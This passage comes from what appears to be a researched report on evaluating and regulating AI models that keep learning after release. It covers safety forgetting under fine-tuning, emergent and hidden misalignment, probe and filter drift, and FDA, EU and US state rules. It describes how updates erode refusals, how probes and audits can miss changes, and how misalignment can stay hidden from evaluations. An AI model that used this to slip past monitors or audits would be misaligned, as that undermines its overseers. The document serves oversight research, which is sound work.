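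Faster updates make rollback harder even when each one is a separate release. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognize that HH was bad. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, about 14 more would have come out in that time. The developer would have to find out which of them shared the fault before choosing one to restore.

If the model learns separately for each user, there may be no common state to restore. Returning everyone to the original release is simple, but it erases what the good copies learned. Finding each user's last good state requires testing their copies separately. For a million users, giving each current copy 1,000 test prompts would take a billion replies, and the older copies would still need testing.

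Supporters of learning models can reply that frequent snapshots preserve rollback, and that an operator doesn't have to keep every snapshot forever. The operator could keep 7 daily, 12 weekly and 12 monthly copies, 31 in all. In the earlier example of a million users with personal weights, this would reduce the storage cost from about $730,000 a month to about $62,000. However, when an operator wants to restore an older state, the nearest good copy may date from up to a month before it.

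A second reply is to make updates separable, so that the operator can remove a bad one and keep the rest. If W₀ is the original set of weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the updates, the current weights are

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

If a model keeps learning after a bad update, subtracting that update doesn't properly undo its effects, because the later updates depended on it. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward a target at each step. A bad conversation with a target of 10 moves the weight from 0 to 5, and a good conversation with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the first update leaves −1.5, but without the bad conversation the weight would have been 1. The subtraction overcorrects because part of the second update was already undoing the first. To get the correct weight, the operator has to return to the snapshot from before the bad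 update and repeat the later learning without it.

Keeping new learning in an adapter, separate from the original weights, works better. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, and deleting one user's adapter leaves other users' adapters unchanged. When several adapters are active at once, removing one may change the effect of the others, as Arif and colleagues' experiments with stacked safety patches suggest. The remaining combination therefore needs new tests.

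An operator can use snapshots or adapters to return to an earlier state, but only testing can establish which states are good. A practical compromise is to fully evaluate one snapshot at regular intervals and keep it ready to serve. If this happens every 30 days, rolling back to the newest evaluated snapshot loses at most about a month of learning, plus whatever the model learned during the evaluation. The operator would still need an older fallback in case the evaluation missed the fault, as OpenAI's tests did with HH.

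## What changing the weights does to earlier safety results

An operator who fully evaluates a model that keeps learning every 30 days wants to know how much of the last result still holds on day 29. Most of the evidence comes from a different situation, in which researchers deliberately fine-tune a small open model (typically 2 to 9 billion parameters) on a new task and repeat the safety tests.

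These experiments are good evidence that ordinary learning can damage safety, because the training data are often harmless and in-service learning would change the weights by similar methods. They are weak evidence of how fast this would happen in a product, because they measure the loss per training task, not per day or per thousand users, and a task usually means several thousand examples of the same kind. The worst results also come from models that saw no safety examples alongside the new material, whereas a developer training on live use could mix some in and test each update before release. Commercial models have probably also had more safety training than these small ones. But size alone doesn't protect a model, since *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which forgetting got worse as models grew. Work on test-time training,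 in which a model adjusts its weights while it works on a task, is closer to in-service learning, and *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that attackers can use it to get past a model's safety training.

### How models forget their safety training

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose an earlier skill while learning a new one. Training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces errors on the current examples, so a model can become less likely to refuse requests if none of the new examples require a refusal.

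Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix alone and adds to it the product of two much smaller matrices. Their safety score averages three measures: the share of harmful requests the model refuses, its truthfulness, and its freedom from social bias. An extended run added finance and science:

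| Training so far | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with 10% safety data | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Medicine, law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Medicine, law, code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, then finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| The same, then science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

Training on the first three domains with ordinary LoRA lowered the model's safety score by 47.8 points. Refusal makes up a third of the score, so lost refusals can account for at most 33.3 of those points, and the model must also have become less truthful or more biased. Meanwhile, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, and its performance in the new domains rose from 38.2 to 62.7, so a team that tracked only capability would have thought the updates a success.

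SafeAnchor, the method the paper proposes, first uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changes to the adapter would most affect safe behavior. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90% of the measured sensitivity. It then removes those directions from each training step. If V holds the safety directions and g is the step that the new task calls for, the model takes the step

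g′ = g − VVᵀg

The method removes the part of each weight update that lies along a safety direction. For example, with two weights and a safety direction along the second, an update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, because applying it strictly in every layer lowered scores on the new tasks by 4.4 points. After training on each domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and briefly retrains it on safety examples if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original.

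After three domains, the model kept 93.2% of its original safety score and came within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA on the new tasks. This is a big improvement, but the model still lost about two points per domain, with no sign of leveling off after five. The prompts used for monitoring and one of the final tests both come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, which might slightly inflate the result. Monitoring and retraining added only 1.5 points, so the overlap can't explain much of the improvement.

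How much of its safety training a model loses also depends on the data used to fine-tune it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, simulated a service that fine-tunes models on customers' data. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned separate copies on three harmless tasks and measured how often each copy complied with harmful requests. The rate was 6.2% after training on film-review sentiment, 46.4% after Python code and 66.0% after school mathematics. When one in ten training examples was harmful, the rates were 78.3%, 86.9% and 76.7% respectively. A safe result after one update is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, since film-review training produced the lowest of the six rates with clean data and the second highest with some harmful data.

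Alssum and colleagues then tried established remedies for forgetting. The most reliable was dark experience replay, which stores a few hundred safety prompts with the safe model's logits for them, and penalizes the model for departing from those logits. With 10% harmful data, it kept compliance with harmful requests between 1.7% and 5.9%. Learning without forgetting keeps the model's internal representations of the customer's data close to those of the safe model, and requires no stored safety prompts. With this method, compliance after the mathematics task was 2.7% with 10% harmful data but 55.6% with 20%, so testing only at 10% would not have revealed the failure at 20%.

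*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes a 2024 theory of "safety basins", regions of weights where a model stays safe but at whose edges safety suddenly collapses. Such sudden changes would make any forecast from past updates unreliable. The SafeAnchor scores appear to decline more steadily, but Guo and colleagues tested the model only once per domain, about every 940 training steps, so they could not have seen whether safety declined gradually or suddenly within a domain.

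### Rehearsing earlier safety examples

Rehearsal mixes old material into new training, as Arif and colleagues did with their safety patches. The developer can train the model on approved answers to the old prompts, or train it to keep the logits it originally gave. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested these methods separately and together. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions, adding 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples of each task. The table gives averages over three task orders. Its harmless requests come from a benchmark of prompts that look dangerous but aren't.

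| Training | Mistral: complies with harmful requests | Mistral: refuses harmless ones | Llama: complies with harmful requests | Llama: refuses harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With approved answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
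| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Using approved answers made Mistral far safer, but also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless requests. Keeping the original logits preserved most of its old behavior, so it still helped with about half of the harmful requests. The second method is better for keeping an earlier evaluation valid, because it changes the model's behavior least. Someone who wants a safer model may prefer approved answers, but then has to test again for both help with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Scores on the new tasks would not have revealed these differences, because they were similar whichever method the researchers used.

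Without rehearsal, Llama complied with between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests depending on the order of the tasks, and complied most often when the science questions came last. Guo and colleagues found almost no such effect, with final scores for ordinary LoRA between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. They used different domains, models and safety measures, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. A developer whose model learns from live use does not control the order in which topics arrive, and should probably plan for the less favorable result.

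### Emergent misalignment

A model that forgets its safety training stops refusing requests it used to refuse. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broader misbehavior disappeared. The training text was almost identical, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent behind the code.

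As an explanation, the 2026 paper identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations, present before any fine-tuning, that works like a bad character the model can adopt. Removing those directions throughout the narrow training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without any fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights afterward did not remove the tendency. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse. If that holds for models that learn from their users, a few bad examples in each of many subjects could do more damage than the same total number in one subject.

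Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of emergent misalignment unresolved, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior and reports refusals separately. This design is sensible because a test made up only of harmful requests could miss a model that still refuses them but has begun to give bad advice.

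*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models became misaligned after training on bad data, and later training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general evaluations. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad data. A model that keeps learning could therefore pick up a bad tendency in March, appear to recover in April, and still misbehave for users whose prompts resemble the data that caused it. To find the tendency, evaluators would need test prompts based on the model's training data, which is another reason to keep that data.

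Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow training could predict its alignment scores on those prompts afterward. If this works on larger models, evaluators could focus mostly on the prompts most likely to draw misaligned responses.

### Certifying a region of weights

Retesting would be unnecessary if someone could prove in advance that no permitted update breaks the property that was tested. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for small networks. They give every weight θᵢ an interval, so that together the intervals form a box T in the space of weights:

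lᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ uᵢ

Let φ be 1 when the model answers a test question wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly. For a test set of N questions, they look for the largest box in which even the worst model has an error rate of at most δ:

max over θ in T of (1/N) Σ φ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ

It is impossible to test every model in the box, so the method calculates bounds on the output instead. Suppose a classifier labels an input positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, with w₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and w₂ between −0.6 and −0.4. For the input (2, 1), the lowest possible score is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so every model in the box labels it positive. In a deeper network, the method carries such intervals from layer to layer. An optimizer then widens the box as long as the worst-case error rate stays acceptable.

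After that, the developer can train the model on any data. If an update moves w₁ to 1.5, the system sets it to 1.2, the nearest value inside the box. Unlike the remedies for forgetting, this method gives a guarantee that does not depend on the data or the training method, so even poisoned data cannot break it.

The certificate needs a correction because the test set is only a sample. With N questions and a confidence level of 1 − β, the correction to the error rate is

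√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

For 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a box that guarantees 90% accuracy on the test set guarantees about 86% on new questions from the same source.

A certificate of this kind for refusals would be valuable. If evaluators fixed the box, drew 3,000 new harmful prompts and proved that every model in the box refused all of them, the 3/n rule would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate of any later version inside the box, without an added term for drift.

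Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a much more modest property, a minimum accuracy on the earlier task. One of their networks recognizes handwritten digits and has two small convolutional layers followed by a dense one. With ResNet18, a larger image model, they updated only the last layer after the first task. In the language experiments, which classified hate speech and sentiment, they trained and certified one linear layer that takes its input from an embedding model whose weights stayed fixed.

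This will be difficult to scale up because the calculated bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and the early layers may end up with almost no room to change. A safe box can also prevent a model from learning a new task well. In one digit experiment, a model confined to the basic box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of data from that task to decide which weights needed room. Developers often won't have such a sample for a deployed model, because they don't know what users will ask next.

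### Learning inside the rounding interval

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, also keep each weight inside an interval, but take the interval from quantization. A 4-bit file stores each block of weights using only 16 different values and a scaling factor, so many original values round to the same stored one. If the neighboring stored values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. Liu and colleagues call this interval a cell and let new learning change the weight within it.

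For a stored weight ŵ, the model in use has the weight

w = ŵ + M × tanh(v)

where M is the distance from ŵ to the nearer edge of the cell, less a small safety margin, and v is a number that training can change freely. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so w cannot leave the cell. In the example, M is 0.049 and w stays between 0.251 and 0.349. Rounding w gives 0.3 again, whatever the model has learned.

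The released file never changes. The update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 GB for models with around 30 billion weights, and deleting it restores the release exactly. In tests on published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the updated models recalled 83–99% of a set of new facts. Liu and colleagues checked up to 24 billion weights at once and found only two cases, both in long training sequences, where a single weight out of 1.4 billion had left its cell.

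An ordinary adapter kept in a separate file can be deleted just as easily, but the model forgets less when the adapter's changes stay inside the cells. In all 16 comparisons where training had worked properly, moving the changes back inside the cells reduced the damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

This does not make the updated model safe. Liu and colleagues say that it is a different function from the release and that they do not claim the release's validation carries over. The operator does keep a fixed reference to return to at any time. When one training run went badly wrong and they moved every weight back into its cell, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was still above 2 million, compared with about 11 for the release. Their advance estimate of how far in-cell changes could shift the model's predictions was too low by a factor of between 16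 and 383. In a sequence of six updates, the score on one common-sense benchmark fell by 13.7 points.

Each update also uses up some of the remaining room for learning. If each one leaves 80% of what remained before it, which is typical of the smaller models, about a quarter of the original room is left after six updates. The operator can then round the updated weights to a new 4-bit file and start again, but that file is a new release and needs its own tests.

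Auditors can also miss updates made by in-cell learning, because the hash of the released file will match the evaluation report even when users are talking to an updated model. An auditor has to check the hash of the update file too, and confirm which update the server has loaded.

### Monitors that read the model's activations

Some operators monitor models with probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to flag signs of, for example, a harmful request. A probe takes little compute to run, but it depends on how one particular set of weights represents information.

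Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways, and retested the same probes without changing them. Probes were scored by AUC, here the chance that a probe gives a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA fine-tuning, and 54% after fine-tuning a quantized model. Across all the updates, probes for private information failed most often (57%) and probes for refusals failed least often (8%).

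The updated models usually still contained the information, and new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which needs no labeled examples, often worked too. In one set of tests, it repaired all 111 probes that needed repair. Reinforcement learning may do more lasting damage. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained on coding tasks, and retraining the probe raised it only to 0.792. By contrast, *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well after post-training as before, as long as they read the activations at the text itself.

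A probe that still ranks examples correctly after an update can fail, because it raises an alarm only above a score the operator chose beforehand. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before, but about 15% of harmless prompts now set off the alarm.

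Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in published models. They compared earlier and later versions of models in 18 pairings, leaving the probe and its threshold unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten pairings, and in the worst case rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes needed attention.

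An increase like this is easy to notice, because users complain and reviewers have too many cases to read. A drop in alarms is more dangerous, because it could easily look like better behavior by users when the probe is missing more harmful prompts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. That release also changed how the model handles long inputs, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

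Many of the large shifts occurred when an instruction-trained model replaced the base model on which the researchers had built the probe, a bigger change than most updates to a deployed model would be. In six of eight updates between instruction-trained models, the false-alarm rate changed by no more than a factor of two. An operator can also correct the shift with little effort by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold so that 1% exceed it again. For a model that keeps learning, software could do this after every update. Resetting the threshold would not restore a probe that can no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the operator also needs some labeled harmful examples.

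Interpretability findings can also stop holding without any warning. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction" in models' activations, and an auditor might track it to check whether a model remains safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that this direction rotated by almost the same amount in two versions of Mistral, although one complied with about 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%. In the original Llama, deleting the direction removed 69% of refusals. After the model was trained on approved answers, it refused nearly every harmful request, but deleting the newly measured direction removed only 6% of refusals. An auditor could still have measured a direction, but it no longer explained much of the model's behavior.

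### Output filters, red-team findings and safety cases

Duan notes that filters that read only prompts and answers are easier to reuse than probes, because they do not depend on a model's internal states. But developers measured the filter's miss rate on the old model's answers, and that rate can change with the new model. If the new model phrases dangerous advice more indirectly, the filter may let more of it through. These misses produce no alert, whereas users complain when the filter blocks harmless answers. To estimate the misses, someone has to label a new sample of answers that the filter allowed.

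Red-team findings may no longer hold after a model's weights change. Testers can replay attacks that worked before and see at once whether they still work. The attacks that failed are often more important, because one of them may now succeed, and nobody will know until someone tries it again. Replaying a stored collection of attacks finds only some of the new weaknesses, because skilled testers adapt their attacks to the model they are testing. After training Llama-2 on three domains, Guo and colleagues used an automated search to find text that, when added to a harmful request, would get the model to comply. The version trained with ordinary LoRA refused only 31% of these requests, compared with 78% for SafeAnchor. Replaying text found by searching against the original model might have missed some of that weakness.

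A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can depend on all of the results above. One step may say that the model cannot carry out a certain attack, and another that a probe would catch 95% of attempts. Further learning can give the model the skill to carry out the attack, or shift the probe's scores so that the 95% figure no longer holds. Neither change shows in the document, so the safety case can become wrong without anyone noticing unless each step is linked to a test that someone repeats. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of stored weights. For a learning model, each step should therefore name the weights on which evaluators tested it, and say how much change, or how many updates, it can tolerate before they must retest it.

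## How regulators treat models that change after approval

Product regulators usually examine a product before it goes on sale and assume that it will change little afterward. For AI, they have had to decide how to treat products that do change. They can approve one version of a model, a whole configuration, or a procedure for making changes. A good test of any set of rules is how it handles a model whose developer trains it every night on that day's use and deploys the new weights the next morning if they pass automated tests.

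### The FDA and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change.

The FDA's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguished locked from adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process. These definitions suit image classifiers better than chatbots, because a chatbot with frozen weights can still answer the same question in many ways due to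 random sampling, and so does not count as locked.

In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

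1. **Description of modifications.** This lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer will make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device gets the same change or adapts to its own hospital or patients.
2. **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and update devices. It sets the pass marks in advance, and a change that fails does not go out.
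3. **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it, so that small declines cannot add up unnoticed. The guidance also includes a question about whether the manufacturer will have a plan for rolling back an update, but only as something to consider.

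The FDA approves a specific version of a device together with a plan for changing it, which it treats as part of the device. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an approved plan can have serious legal consequences, including seizure of the device. A competitor that wants to show its own product is equivalent must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

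### A worked example

One of the FDA's examples is intensive-care software that monitors heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original catches 900 of 1,000 recorded episodes, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The retrained model catches 895, missing 20 that the original caught and catching 15 that it missed. The difference is −0.5 points, with a standard error of

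√(20 + 15 − 5²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0059

or about 0.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.7 to +0.7 points. Even the lower end is within the margin, so the model passes on sensitivity. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can update the label, inform users and release the new version.

In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorization to market this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. This limit is sensible because a model can detect episodes well and still predict them unreliably.

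### Devices on the market

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorized between 2023 and 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) authorized in 2024. The two studies evidently counted AI devices differently.

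Probably no authorized medical device keeps learning while in use. FDA official Jessica Paulsen said in November 2024 that the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, October 2026) still described marketed devices as "generally locked", though "generally" allows for exceptions.

An update under a plan looks much like an ordinary software release. Fibresolve, for example, analyzes chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those data are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and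 specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

The plan allowed version 2 to be up to 10 points worse than version 1 on either measure, and version 2 passed easily. That allowance was generous, because a 10-point fall in sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the cases that version 1 caught. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

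Monitoring after release is weak. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices, which found that the FDA's database misses gradual declines in accuracy because a decline does not count as an adverse event. Their system, AEGIS, compares each retrained model with a fixed reference and separately checks the model in use. In one test, a retrained model for predicting sepsis had a sensitivity of 70.2%, which was above the safety floor of 65% but 2.1 points below the reference, so AEGIS sent it for clinical review.

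Its drift detector reliably flagged data from a different hospital only in batches of about 500 patients or more. Few hospital departments see that many new patients in a day, so a nightly update would often go out before the detector had enough data.

Generative models may need different rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had apparently not authorized any generative AI device by June 2026. In August, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

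### Medical devices in China and Europe

China's regulator is stricter. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that the regulator does not allow a medical device to learn while in use. A new algorithm normally needs a new review, but retraining on new data needs one only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version.

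Statistical significance is a poor measure of how important a change is. A manufacturer with few test cases may find no significant difference after a large change, while one with many may need a review for a tiny improvement.

According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, EU medical device law does not explicitly provide for approving algorithms that learn after release, and any significant change to an algorithm needs a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that the reform's change plans would cover anticipated changes but not open-ended learning. The FDA's plans have the same limit, because a regulator can hardly judge a plan in advance without knowing which changes it permits.

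### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written its guidance for frozen models. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval, but excludes adaptive and online learning.

Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. A developer can freeze a model trained by reinforcement learning before approval, so adding the method does not by itself allow aircraft systems that learn in flight. EASA's announcement does not mention online learning.

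EASA is still preparing binding rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* says the rulemaking is based on Issue 02, so the rules may well keep the restriction to frozen models.

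In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists configuration control among the evidence it expects, along with monitoring for data drift and declining performance.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and certain safety functions in regulated products. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. For many of these uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

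Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires that description to be detailed and to explain how the system will stay compliant.

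This resembles the FDA's approach, except that no regulator has to approve the planned changes first if the provider assesses its own system. Afdideh and colleagues also find it unclear what counts as a substantial modification. Medical device manufacturers have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, so a change that the Act allows might still need a new assessment under device law.

Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system that keeps learning in service will train on its own biased outputs. For example, a hiring system that learns only from applicants it recommended may never receive evidence that it wrongly rejected others.

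Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to automatically log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A model that updates nightly would go through about 180 versions in that time. These articles do not explicitly require anyone to keep the old weights. Without those weights, an investigator could read the log of an interaction but could not replay it on the version of the model that produced it.

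Article 73 generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Because this rule concerns alterations made during an investigation, it does not clearly cover a routine update that overwrites evidence of the cause.

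Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act places continuing duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, but does not require approval before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat all later training by the developer as part of the same model's life, so an update does not automatically count as a new model under the Act.

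Developers of the most powerful models can voluntarily follow the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice to show compliance. Before release, they explain in a Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new tools, and serious incidents.

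When a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The Code handles ordinary releases well. But with nightly training, each update might be too small to require a new report, even if the total change over three months would require one. The developer might then notice the problem only after release, when the Code allows a "reasonable" time to update the report.

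Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules against developers whether or not they signed the Code. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's information is insufficient. It can request access to the model through an API or to the source code. Under Articles 93 and 101, it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not explicitly require the developer to keep the weights fixed during an evaluation, so the Commission would need to ask for a snapshot.

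### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, also relies on disclosure instead of approval. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 10²³ every night would reach the threshold after 100 nights.

The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. It does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its definition is partly binding, but it can choose a lenient one.

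SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has a similar rule for substantially modified models and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

In both states, reportable incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A gradual fall in how often a model refuses dangerous requests would not normally qualify, and the FDA's database also misses gradual changes of this kind.

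### The nightly update under each set of rules

| Rules | What the approval or duty attaches to | Are nightly updates allowed? | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a change plan | A version and a procedure for changing it | In principle | Whether each night's weights need a new label and device identifier |
| China, medical devices | A registered version | Not if the device learns in use | Little, for this case |
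| EASA guidance | A frozen configuration | Outside its scope | What evidence a learning model would need |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system and the changes planned at its first assessment | Yes, if planned and documented | How precisely the provider must describe the changes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | One model throughout its updates | Yes | When small changes add up to a material one |
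| California and New York | Each new or substantially modified version | Yes | Which earlier version to compare with |

The FDA's guidance allows for devices that adapt continuously and suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates. Testing those updates would be the hard part. In the intensive-care example, suppose every night's candidate is really 2 points less sensitive than the original. With a 95% interval, each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so about nine would pass in a year. The manufacturer would need a steady supply of fresh, expert-labeled test cases, because testing 365 candidates on the same 1,000 episodes would gradually select models that happen to do well on those episodes.

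Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, it matters a great deal how specifically a provider must describe a planned change. A provider might write that its hiring system "will learn from recruiters' decisions", or it might specify the data, the permitted range of error rates and the tests for each update. An assessor can check only the second description, which also better fits Annex IV's requirement for detail. But the AI Act sets no numerical limits, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same plan.

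For general-purpose models, the main gap is the lack of a requirement for a fixed baseline. A developer that compares each night's model only with the previous one may never find a substantial change. The Code comes closer to requiring a fixed baseline than the state laws do, because it calls for checking whether the original justification still holds. Regulators could close the gap by adopting the FDA's recommendation to compare every new version with the original as well as with the version before it.
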